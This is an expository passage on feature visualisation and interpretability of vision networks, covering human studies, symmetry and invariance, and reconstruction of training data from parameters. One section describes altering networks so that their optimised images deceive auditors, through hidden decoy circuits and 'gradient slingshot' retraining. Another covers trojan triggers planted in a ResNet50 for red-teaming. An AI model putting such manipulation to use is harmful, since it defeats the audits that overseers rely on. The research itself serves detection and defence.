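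In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for optimised images and 91% for photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing channels whose optimised images looked especially clear.

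One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to help us understand how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if that is the purpose, but the experiment cannot show which images better reveal how a network behaves on unusual inputs.

Optimised images might still be better at separating causes from correlations. Photographs that activate a dog-eye detector usually show the rest of the dog's face too, while an optimised image might show the eye alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a grey or coloured square. One square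 reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

Participants were right 67% of the time with optimised images and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs or the other alternatives. Without any reference images, they were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%. The experimenters took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the participants, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores. Optimised images therefore helped a little, but gave no special advantage in identifying causes. However, the squares had a fixed size and shape, and may often have covered more or less than the feature that mattered.

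Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first kind of test to nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants scored about 80% with photographs, and less with optimised images in every network tested with both. The researchers did not test optimised images for vision transformers because they knew of no method they considered sound for making them. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its optimised images more helpful, but photographs remained better.

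The test photographs in these comparisons came from the extremes of each unit's responses. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Even at that level, participants shown optimised images as examples scored close to 50%. Scores also fell sharply when the examples were photographs. Seeing what activates a unit most therefore did little to help participants recognise other images that activate it strongly.

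This could happen if a unit responded to one thing at its maximum and to something else at lower levels. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the activations of the units they examined formed a single smooth peak, without a separate group of very high values. But a smooth distribution does not rule it out, because the activations for burritos and dogs could overlap and form a single peak too.

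People also had trouble knowing when the optimised images had misled them. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw optimised images.

### Do newer methods change this?

Both the methods and their results on these tests have improved since 2017. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a covered-photograph experiment in which 174 participants made significantly better predictions with images from the phase-only method MACO than with images from the 2017 method. Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test with 42 people and nine hidden neurons of ResNet50. Participants answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method.

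These scores are much higher than the 67% from 2021, but even the 2017 method scored far higher than before, so the test was probably easier. Nine neurons are also too few to represent a whole network. More importantly, neither experiment reports a comparison with photographs. This would be especially useful for VITAL, which relies on patches of photographs, because people might do just as well with those patches. The newer experiments show that optimisation methods have improved, but not whether any of them is better than looking at photographs.

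Photographs can also mislead, because they often show a feature together with its usual surroundings. Zhou and colleagues point out a statistical problem as well. When high activations are rare, many of the photographs that activate a unit above a given threshold will be only just above it. A slightly different threshold can then change the selection and what the unit seems to mean. They propose sampling images at a range of activations, which addresses both this problem and the narrowness of a single maximum.

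### Does the network process optimised images normally?

A network may reach the same output in different ways. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how Inception V1 processes photographs of a class with how it processes an image optimised for that class. To measure whether the two kinds of image activated the same units in each earlier layer, they ranked the units from most to least active for each image and compared the rankings (a rank correlation). They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

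In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. In many of these layers, the activations for a crocodile photograph were as similar to those for a pizza or a flower as to those for the optimised crocodile. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This is good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image differently even when they produce the same output, and it may explain why optimised images reveal only a limited amount about how the network processes photographs. It doesn't show that optimised images contain no relevant features. The standard of comparison is strict, so a line drawing of a crocodile might also differ from a photograph of one in most layers.

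Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which did not activate for any photograph in the ImageNet training set. These made up 2% to 4% of the units in three ResNets, but Inception V1 had almost none. Some entire channels were silent, and their optimised images looked as detailed as those of other channels. A detailed image is therefore no evidence that the network uses the pattern when it classifies photographs. Even for an active unit, the image does not show what later layers do with the response. To find that out, researchers have to intervene in the network, as Flovik did with the church feature.

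### What can the extremes of a function guarantee?

The problems so far might come from imperfect searches, so Geirhos and colleagues considered an ideal search that always finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation. They asked how accurately someone who knew these inputs and their activations could predict the activation f(x) for any other input x.

A simple strategy is to guess the midpoint of the extremes, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every input. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any strategy and any network, there is another network with the same extremes for which the strategy is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

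The minimum and maximum of a function don't determine its values in between. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1. Let f₁ rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.9, and then linearly to 1 at x = 1. Let f₂ rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 0.1, and then linearly to 1 at x = 1. An ideal search gives the same result for both functions, a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is about 0.006 and f₂ is about 0.994, so someone who knows only the extremes can't even tell which one the value at x = 0.5 is closer to.

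Both functions are increasing and piecewise linear, so knowing this would not help tell them apart. The following table shows which assumptions do help.

| What is known about the function | Can one predict its value? | Can one tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | no | no |
| It is always increasing, convex, or made of linear pieces | no | no |
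| It has a known limit on its steepness | no | only if the limit is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | no | no |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

Two points determine a straight line, so the two extremes are enough to determine a linear function of one input. They are not enough when there are two pixels, each between 0 and 1. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but for the image (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

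The result for linear functions depends on how the search limits the image. Geirhos and colleagues limit each pixel separately. If the search instead fixes the norm of the image at ρ, the optimised image x* = ρw/‖w‖ and its activation a* = ρ‖w‖ give a linear neuron's weights exactly, as w = a*x*/ρ². In the earlier example, ρ² = 20, x* = (4, −2) and a* = 10, which gives the correct weights, (2, −1). Someone who knows the neuron is linear can then predict its response to any image. This does not carry over to deep networks, which are not linear.

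If the steepness of a network has a known limit, the activation cannot drop far within a short distance of the optimised image. For example, if the activation can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and its maximum is 10, any image within a distance of 2 has an activation of at least 8. But adversarial examples show that ordinary networks can be very steep, so their limits are likely too large to be useful.

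The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every possible input, including static. A strategy fails this standard if it is badly wrong about a single image, even if it is right about almost all photographs. The proof is therefore compatible with people scoring 82% in an experiment. It also assumes that people know only the unit's extremes, whereas researchers can measure its response to as many other images as they like. Researchers need such measurements, or knowledge of the network's structure, to justify conclusions about ordinary inputs.

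Simpler units might still be easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps. People found units somewhat easier to interpret when the direction changed less (correlation −0.36). Over the entire search, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The researchers call this very preliminary evidence and suggest designing networks whose units behave more linearly.

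### Networks altered to produce misleading images

Since the extremes determine so little of a function, someone can change them without changing much else. Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. The circuit contains a classifier e(x), which outputs 1 for images that come from a search and 0 for photographs. The classifier was right about 99.5% of the time, because the two kinds of image look so different. In simplified form, the altered unit is

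A(x) = max(0, F(x) − k·e(x)) + max(0, D(x) − k·(1 − e(x))),

where F is the original unit, D is a decoy and k is a large number. Suppose F is 3, D is 8 and k is 100. For a photograph, the decoy's term becomes zero and A is 3, the same as the original unit. For an image from a search, the original unit's term becomes zero and A is 8. The search therefore maximises the decoy, which can be anything, and the researchers used one that produced the Mona Lisa. In another test, they used the circuit to exchange the optimised images of all the classes. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

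Their second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

An inspector could discover these additions by examining the architecture. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, by Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, presents a method that leaves the architecture unchanged and further trains the existing parameters. This training changes how a unit responds to the unnatural images that a search passes through, but barely changes its responses to real photographs. In one test, the optimised image for the class "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian. The network's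 accuracy fell from 76% to about 75%, and it recognised wolf spiders as well as before.

Bareeva and colleagues also present a simple defence that recovers what the unit actually responds to. Manipulation is mainly a concern for auditors, who may be given a doctored version of a network that somebody else trained. It gives researchers no reason to suspect deception in a network they trained themselves, although that network has the same gap between photographs and optimised images.

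### When the search finds something real

Shinkle and Lescroart's brain-scan experiments confirmed that optimised images can produce a stronger response in the brain, not just in the model. This is a success for activation maximisation even if the images do not represent everything that activates a region.

Optimised images can also reveal features that are missing from the available data, an advantage that experiments with ordinary photographs cannot measure. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 flaws, known as trojans, in a ResNet50 network. Each trojan made the network misclassify images that contained a particular trigger. For instance, a smiley-face patch made it classify almost any image as a bullfrog, and a fork often made it classify an image as a cicada. Four trojans were triggered by patches,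 four by visual styles and four by ordinary objects. Because the researchers had chosen the triggers, they knew which features the optimised images should reveal.

One study tested seven existing methods for generating images, four of which were versions of activation maximisation, along with two new methods. People looked at ten images from a method and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The most successful existing method used an image generator, instead of plain activation maximisation, to make patches that change the network's answer when pasted into other pictures.

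The difference in objectives may explain this. Both cicadas and forks activate the "cicada" output of the altered network, so a search for the highest activation can simply produce a cicada. A search for a patch that makes the network classify other pictures as "cicada" can also produce a cicada, but researchers can penalise patches that look like the target class, as some entries in a later competition did.

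In that competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), five teams tried to identify four secret triggers. One team, Tagade and Rumbelow, used a form of activation maximisation with weak priors. They had noticed that maximising the class logit tended to hide trojans behind the stronger natural features of the class, so they changed the objective and added a term that encouraged varied images. The natural features still tended to dominate, but the team correctly named a spoon, a carrot and a chair. For the fourth trigger, a potted plant, they guessed a Christmas tree.

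These correct guesses are strong evidence that optimised images can expose real and unexpected features of a network. Two other teams identified all four triggers, one by training a generator to make patches and the other by measuring the network's sensitivity to concepts described in words. Across the two studies, people identified all the patches and objects with the help of at least some methods, but visual styles remained difficult. Trojans may also be easier to find than accidental flaws, because networks tend to learn the connection between a trigger and its output especially strongly.

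## Why can the search not single out one member of an orbit?

If a unit is invariant to a symmetry, then by definition every transformed copy of the best image activates it exactly as strongly as the image itself. Even a perfect search therefore has no unique answer, and which copy it finds depends on the random noise it started from.

### The best inputs come in whole orbits

Suppose f is invariant and x* has the highest activation among all inputs whose norm is at most ρ. For any transformation g in the group, f(gx*) = f(x*). Because g is orthogonal, gx* has the same norm as x*, so it also satisfies the constraint and is a maximiser too. If x* is only a local maximum, where gradient ascent often stops, then gx* is also a local maximum, because g maps the inputs near x* onto the inputs near gx* without changing any distance or activation.

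Some methods search for many inputs at once, for example to recover a whole training set. Elbaz and colleagues prove that if the network is invariant, the objective stays the same even when each input is transformed differently. A set of ten digit images therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good versions under mirror flips, or fewer if some of the images are symmetric. If two recovered 3s face opposite ways, this doesn't show that the training set contained both orientations.

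### The starting point decides which copy appears

A gradient search sees only its immediate surroundings, so it might still favour one copy over another. To rule this out, compare a small change v to the input x with the matching change gv to the input gx. Both lead to the same activation, because f(gx + gv) = f(g(x + v)) = f(x + v). Both changes also have the same length, again because g is orthogonal. The direction of steepest increase at gx must therefore be the transformed version of the direction at x:

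∇f(gx) = g∇f(x).

The input gradient of an invariant function is equivariant. For instance, the function x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁). At the input (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), and swapping the input's coordinates to get (1, 3) also swaps the gradient's, giving (3, 1).

Now take one step of gradient ascent from gx₀ instead of x₀:

gx₀ + η∇f(gx₀) = gx₀ + ηg∇f(x₀) = g(x₀ + η∇f(x₀)) = gx₁.

A step from gx₀ gives the transformed version of the step from x₀. This remains true when we rescale the image to a fixed norm and when we repeat the step, so if a search from x₀ ends at x*, a search from gx₀ ends at gx*. If g is a mirror flip, each image in the second search is the mirror image of the corresponding image in the first.

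Only the choice of x₀ could still favour one member of the orbit. Elbaz and colleagues drew every pixel of the starting image independently from the same normal distribution, so any noise pattern is as likely as its mirror image. For each pattern that leads to x*, an equally likely one leads to gx*, so all members of the orbit have the same chance of appearing. If the best image is a letter F and the group is the eight symmetries of the square, each of the eight versions appears in one run out of eight on average.

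These chances are the same for every invariant network, so the position of the result within its orbit reflects the random seed and carries no information about the network. More runs would only measure more precisely how common each version is, and all versions are equally common.

This affects the three ways Erhan and colleagues suggested for handling random starts that lead to different images. Averaging the results of many runs tends to produce the orbit average, which for a handwritten 3 is the faint 8 described earlier. Keeping the result with the highest activation picks arbitrarily among copies with equal scores. Displaying all the results works, as long as the viewer realises that several of them are the same answer. Methods that optimise several images together and penalise similarity between them can also fail, because a picture and its mirror image can differ in most of their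 pixels. The search may therefore satisfy the penalty with two copies of one pattern and never show the other patterns that activate the unit.

### A search with two pixels

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is invariant to swapping the two pixels. Suppose the search is limited to the unit disc, the set of images with norm at most 1. The gradient is (1, 0) where the first pixel is brighter and (0, 1) where the second is. The table shows two searches with a step size of 0.5, which rescale the image to norm 1 whenever it leaves the disc.

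| Step | Search from (0.3, 0.1) | Search from (0.1, 0.3) | Activation in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.077) | (0.077, 0.997) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.999, 0.051) | (0.051, 0.999) | 0.999 |
| Limit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Both searches reach the highest activation possible in the disc, so neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is the better answer. The diagonal x₁ = x₂ cuts the disc in half, and the half in which the starting noise falls determines which point the search reaches. If the search started exactly on the diagonal, where f has a kink, the program would need a rule for breaking ties, but random noise practically never lands there.

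### The orbit itself is still informative

Although the search cannot choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it does rule out every other image in the disc. It can therefore distinguish this function from other functions with the same symmetry:

| Function | Best inputs in the unit disc | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| \|x₁ − x₂\| | (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

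A single run is enough to show that the first function responds to one bright pixel, the second to overall brightness and the third to contrast. For the sum, invariance leaves no ambiguity, because the best input is symmetric and its orbit has only one member.

The same is true of real images. Under the mirror flip, a search can show that a unit responds to a 3 rather than a 7. It can also show how the parts fit together, because a flip moves them all at once. If the optimised image is a cup with its handle next to a spoon, the handle is also next to the spoon in the mirrored version.

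Any comparison between an optimised input and a known image has to allow for the missing information. Elbaz and colleagues measure the distance from a reconstruction x to a training example x′ as

d(x, x′) = min over g of ‖x − gx′‖,

which means trying every transformed copy of the example and keeping the closest. Suppose the example is (0, 1) and a search returns (0.9, 0.1). The ordinary distance is 1.27, which looks like a failure, but the distance to the swapped example is only 0.14. Trying all the copies is easy for eight symmetries, but Elbaz and colleagues warn that it can take a lot of computation for graphs.

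### Graphs and point clouds

For some kinds of data, it doesn't matter which member of the orbit was the original. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Computers usually store it as a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and renumbering the nodes reorders the rows and columns. Three identical atoms in a chain can be numbered in six ways, but these give only three different tables, because the table depends only on the middle atom's number. All three tables describe the same molecule.

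Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, searched for graphs that maximise the probability of a class. Their classifiers average the features of all the nodes before classifying the graph, so the numbering of the nodes does not affect the output. An edge is either present or absent, which rules out ordinary gradient ascent on the table of edges, so they trained a second network to build a graph one edge at a time. They rewarded it when the class probability rose and penalised it when the graph broke a rule, for example by giving an atom too many bonds.

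One classifier had learned to distinguish graphs with a cycle from graphs without one. All the graphs shown for the "cyclic" class contained cycles, and those for the other class had none. Another classifier predicted whether a molecule causes mutations in a bacterium. The graphs for the mutation-causing class often contained rings of carbon atoms and NO₂ groups, both of which chemists associate with mutations. Some of these patterns also appeared when the search started from a nitrogen, oxygen, iodine or fluorine atom instead of carbon. Yuan and colleagues learned this without knowing how the atoms in the training data were numbered.

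Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, made gradient ascent possible by replacing each edge with a probability between 0 and 1. Their search exposed a fault in a classifier that was 99.6% accurate on test graphs. One of its classes was for graphs containing a pattern of coloured nodes called House-X. The classifier gave the optimised graph for this class a probability of 1, although the graph did not contain the pattern. From this graph, Wang and Shen guessed that the classifier relied only on how many neighbours of other colours certain nodes had. They designed eight incorrect patterns that matched House-X in these counts and attached each one to 5,000 graphs. Depending on the pattern, the classifier labelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X.

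This is good evidence that a search can reveal what an invariant network has learned, because the follow-up test did not depend on whether the optimised graph looked convincing. The method is still developing. *GIN-Graph* (2025) uses a generator to produce more reliable graphs and proposes a score for deciding which are valid explanations.

The order is also arbitrary in a point cloud, which describes a 3D object as a list of points on its surface. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network for such data that computes 1,024 features for each point and keeps only the highest value of each feature across the points. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) notes that this is the summation method for sets with a maximum in place of the sum. The two-pixel function max(x₁, x₂) is the simplest example, with each pixel's brightness as its only feature. In a comparison on 40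 kinds of object, a network that took the points as an unsorted list was right 24% of the time, while one that ignored the order by keeping the maxima was right 87% of the time.

Qi and colleagues also visualised what PointNet had learned. They marked the points that supply at least one of the maxima, called critical points, and found that these form a rough skeleton of the object. For individual features, they coloured all the positions in space where the feature has a high value. Neither kind of picture depends on the order of the points, so the invariance does not limit what the pictures can show.

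Invariance makes activation maximisation harder in another way. Tan (2022), in *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs*, applied the method to PointNet and found that a few points moved outward while the shape stayed unrecognisable. Only the points that supply a maximum have a nonzero gradient, so the others do not move. The usual smoothness penalties could not fix this, because they compare neighbours in the data, and two neighbours in an unordered list may lie at opposite ends of the object. Starting from the average of all the test objects in a class didn't help much either. It gave a cluster of points in the middle, as one would expect from averaging lists with unrelated orders, since the first entry might be a table's leg in one list and its top in another.

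*Flow AM* (Tan, 2024) later used a penalty that doesn't depend on the order of the points. It measures how far each point is from the centre and from its nearest neighbour. Combined with a term that makes the network's intermediate activations resemble those for real objects, this penalty produced recognisable shapes. The user therefore loses nothing by not recovering the order, but the search needs a prior that doesn't depend on it.

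### Were the training images upright?

Orientation matters more in other cases. Suppose a hospital suspects that a supplier accidentally mirrored its chest X-rays before training a classifier on them. The hospital runs activation maximisation and gets a chest with the heart on the correct side. If the classifier is invariant to mirror flips, the chance of this result was one half whether or not the supplier had mirrored the X-rays. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand that the supplier had not mirrored them should still be 90% confident.

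When the invariance is built in, the network's outputs for an X-ray and its mirrored copy are equal throughout training. With the same random choices, training on either version therefore leads to the same parameters, so even a better search for the highest activation could not reveal which version was used.

This problem is easy to overlook because people tend to correct pictures without thinking. A researcher who sees a mirrored 3 among the results may flip it before putting it in a paper. This is harmless if the question is whether the unit detects 3s, but the corrected picture is not evidence about the training data, since the correct orientation came from the researcher.

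Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) give a reason not to see the arbitrary orientation as a defect of activation maximisation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, they argue that a faithful explanation of an invariant model has to respect the model's symmetry. For example, if a model's diagnosis does not depend on when a heartbeat starts in a recording, then shifting the recording should shift the part that the explanation highlights by the same amount, but should not change which training examples the explanation identifies as most influential.

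An explanation of an individual input can be tested by checking whether transforming the input transforms the explanation in the same way. Activation maximisation starts from noise instead, but it passes the corresponding test, since transforming the noise transforms the result. A method that always returned an upright image for a flip-invariant network would wrongly suggest that the network responds more strongly to upright images. The faithful answer is the whole orbit, and a single image summarises it fairly if the reader knows which transformations leave the network's response unchanged.

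Crabbé and van der Schaar also show that averaging an explanation over the group makes it more invariant. This works for a list of influential training examples but can ruin an optimised image. In the two-pixel example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has an activation of only 0.5.

### Penalties and image generators

The argument so far assumes that the search maximises f alone. Adding an invariant penalty R does not change the conclusion, because f(x) − λR(x) is then also invariant and the proof still applies. Most common penalties are invariant to flips and quarter-turns. The norm of an image does not change when its pixels are rearranged, and total variation does not change because flips and quarter-turns keep neighbouring pixels next to each other. Small random shifts also preserve the symmetry if left and right shifts are equally likely, but it then holds for the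 probability of each result rather than for each pair of runs.

MACO optimises only the phases of the waves that make up an image, and fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs. This can favour some orientations over others if photographs contain more horizontal lines than vertical ones, for example because of horizons. But the fixed strengths cannot favour an upright image over an upside-down one, because turning an image by 180 degrees changes only the phases of its waves.

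An image generator breaks the symmetry much more strongly. The search now maximises f(G(z)), and if the generator G learned from upright photographs, it may be unable to produce an upside-down dog. The search then returns only upright dogs, even though an upside-down dog would activate the unit just as strongly. The results would be upright even if the classifier had seen only upside-down dogs in training. A researcher could check this by using a generator trained on upside-down photographs, which would produce upside-down dogs without any change to the classifier.

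The sampling method of Zhou and colleagues makes it possible to say exactly how much of the preference comes from the prior. It draws images with probability q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(βa(x)), where p is the distribution of natural images. For an invariant unit, a(x) = a(gx), so the exponential terms cancel:

q(x) / q(gx) = p(x) / p(gx).

If an upright dog is 99 times as probable as the same dog upside-down among natural images, it is also 99 times as probable among the samples. The network has no effect on this ratio, no matter how strongly β weights high activations.

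Methods that start from photographs, such as VITAL, can similarly pass on the photographs' orientation. With generators, other features are also in doubt, such as the lawn under the golf ball. Tan first used generators to get recognisable objects from PointNet, but later reported that such results fail sanity checks. Orientation is the clearest case because we know that an invariant classifier contributed nothing to it.

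### The choice of optimiser

The proof also assumes ordinary gradient steps. Many programs instead use Adam, an optimiser that scales the steps for each coordinate according to how large its gradient has recently been. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show that this makes Adam sensitive to rotations. They trained small networks to separate two groups of points in a plane. Rotating all the points by less than six degrees changed the boundary that Adam learned from curved to straight. With ordinary gradient descent, the boundary rotates with the data.

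Those experiments concern training parameters, but the same thing can happen when searching for inputs. The simplified version of Adam that DePavia and colleagues analyse, for example, uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. For the gradient (2, −1), the step is in the direction (1, −1). Swapping the coordinates gives the gradient (−1, 2) and the step (−1, 1), which is the first step with its coordinates swapped. But rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 0.71) and the step (1, 1), whereas rotating the first step gives (1.41, 0).

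Whether Adam preserves the symmetry therefore depends on whether the transformations mix coordinates. Flips and quarter-turns of an image only move pixel values to new positions. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so its records move along with the pixels, and the search from gx₀ still ends at gx*. Turning an object in a point cloud by 45 degrees mixes its x and y coordinates, and Adam may then reach some orientations more often than others. Searches that adjust waves instead of pixels can also lose the exact symmetry, since flipping an image mixes the two numbers that describe each wave. Any such preference depends on how the optimiser's coordinates line up with the object, and the activation is still equal for all members of the orbit.

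### Hidden units and approximate invariance

An invariant network can contain units that are not invariant. In the two-pixel network from the beginning, the hidden unit h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) has a unique best input in the unit disc, (0.89, −0.45). The network also contains h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁), whose best input is (−0.45, 0.89), and gives both units the same weight in its output. A researcher who looked only at h₁ might conclude that the network detects a bright pixel on the left, when it detects one on the right equally well.

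Learned invariance is a real exception, because it is usually only approximate. Suppose training has produced f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, 0.98x₂). The best input is now (1, 0), with an activation of 1, and (0, 1) is a local maximum with an activation of 0.98. If each pixel of the starting image is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.5, 51% of searches end at (1, 0) and 49% at (0, 1). A single result is therefore almost no evidence of which input gives the higher activation. Keeping the best of nine runs returns (1, 0) more than 99% of the time, which makes the difference in activation look much larger than it is. Comparing the network's activations on both versions of the result is easier and more informative.

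The size of such a preference depends partly on the amount of training data. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, studied networks with one hidden layer on data where some input directions did not affect the correct answer. When the initial weights were very small, training reduced the networks' sensitivity to these directions, relative to the useful ones, by a factor that grew like the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data would halve the remaining relative sensitivity. This effect did not occur with large initial weights. The exact rate may not carry over to flips or rotations, because the directions studied were continuous.

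According to Paccolat and colleagues, the remaining sensitivity comes from chance fluctuations in a finite set of examples, which suggests caution in interpreting a small preference. If the training set included every image and its mirror image, neither orientation was more common, so a preference for one is an accident of that training run. If mirrored copies were rarer than originals, the preference may well point towards the original orientation.

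## What do objectives built on parameter gradients recover?

Activation maximisation scores each candidate input only by its activation, so it cannot distinguish between inputs with equal activations. Another kind of search is meant to recover the network's training examples by comparing candidates with the network's parameters. The comparison uses the parameter gradient, which lists how fast the output would change with each parameter. This search is easiest to understand for ordinary networks, without built-in invariance.

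Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, derived this search from a mathematical result about training. Under certain conditions, the parameters of a trained classifier are a weighted sum of its parameter gradients at the training examples. Someone who has the parameters can therefore look for inputs whose weighted gradients add up to them. The method is called KKT-based reconstruction because the result involves the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard tool of optimisation.

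### Margins and homogeneous networks

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of its output f(x; θ). The margin of an example is y·f(x; θ), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The network's margin is the smallest margin among its training examples, and the examples with this margin lie "on the margin".

A network is homogeneous in its parameters if multiplying all of them by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number:

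f(x; αθ) = αᴸ f(x; θ) for every α > 0.

The network θ₂ max(0, θ₁x) is homogeneous with L = 2, because doubling both parameters quadruples the output. The function max(0, t) is called ReLU. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU are generally homogeneous if they have no skip connections (which carry a signal past a layer) and no biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs) after the first layer.

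Scaling up the parameters doesn't change the sign of the output, so it doesn't change any classification, but it does affect training. Classifiers often minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x; θ))), which shrinks as the margin y·f(x; θ) grows but never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the parameters always reduces the loss further, so the parameters grow without limit while their direction, θ/‖θ‖, converges.

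Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, proved where it settles. The direction approaches that of a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1. For a homogeneous network, this is equivalent to finding the largest margin for parameters of a given size. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be the best solution. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps and unlimited time, so a real network satisfies the conditions only approximately.

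### An equation for the parameters

The KKT conditions give each constraint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and require the derivative of

½‖θ‖² − Σ λᵢ[yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) − 1]

with respect to θ to be zero. The derivative of the first term is θ itself, so

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ).

Another condition makes λᵢ zero for every example not on the margin, so those examples drop out of the equation and we cannot expect the search to recover them.

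The equation is plausible given how gradient descent works. Each training step adds a multiple of yᵢ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ) for every example, and when the margins are large, this multiple is roughly proportional to exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ)). An example with a margin of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a margin of 20. After long training, the parameters have grown so large that their starting values hardly matter, and they come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins.

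In a linear network, f(x; θ) = θ·x, the parameter gradient is the input itself. Suppose the training examples are the two-pixel images (3, 1), with label +1, and (1, 3), with label −1. The smallest parameters that give both a margin of 1 are θ = (½, −½), and the equation holds with both weights equal to ¼:

¼(3, 1) − ¼(1, 3) = (½, −½).

However, the images (2, 0) and (0, 2) satisfy the same equation with the same weights and also have a margin of 1. The parameters of a linear network determine only the weighted sum of the examples, so recovering individual examples requires a nonlinear network.

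### Why nonlinear networks can reveal more

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons computes f(x; θ) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Neuron j is active for an input if wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. The equation for θ then gives, for each neuron,

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢ,

where both sums include only the training examples for which neuron j is active. Because different neurons are active for different examples, their weights contain different sums.

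Suppose one neuron is active only for image A, and another is active for A and B. Dividing each neuron's weights by its v and subtracting the first result from the second leaves λ_B y_B x_B, which is image B multiplied by an unknown number. The same calculation with the biases gives that number, λ_B y_B. Dividing by it recovers image B exactly. In practice, nobody outside the training process knows which neurons are active for which images, and there may be hundreds of images, so recovering them takes a numerical search.

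An activation provides one number per input, whereas the equation for θ contains one equation per parameter, or about 1.8 million for the digit networks described earlier. A training set of 500 digits has 392,000 unknown pixel values and 500 unknown weights. Since there are more equations than unknowns, the parameters could contain enough information to determine the images, although a unique solution isn't guaranteed.

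The two methods also look for different kinds of input. Activation maximisation seeks the highest output, but the training examples in the equation for θ have the smallest margins, so their outputs are the least extreme in the training set. Activation maximisation will find one of these examples only if the example lies at a local maximum.

### The search

To find the training examples, Haim and colleagues keep θ fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the candidates xᵢ and their weights λᵢ. They minimise

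‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

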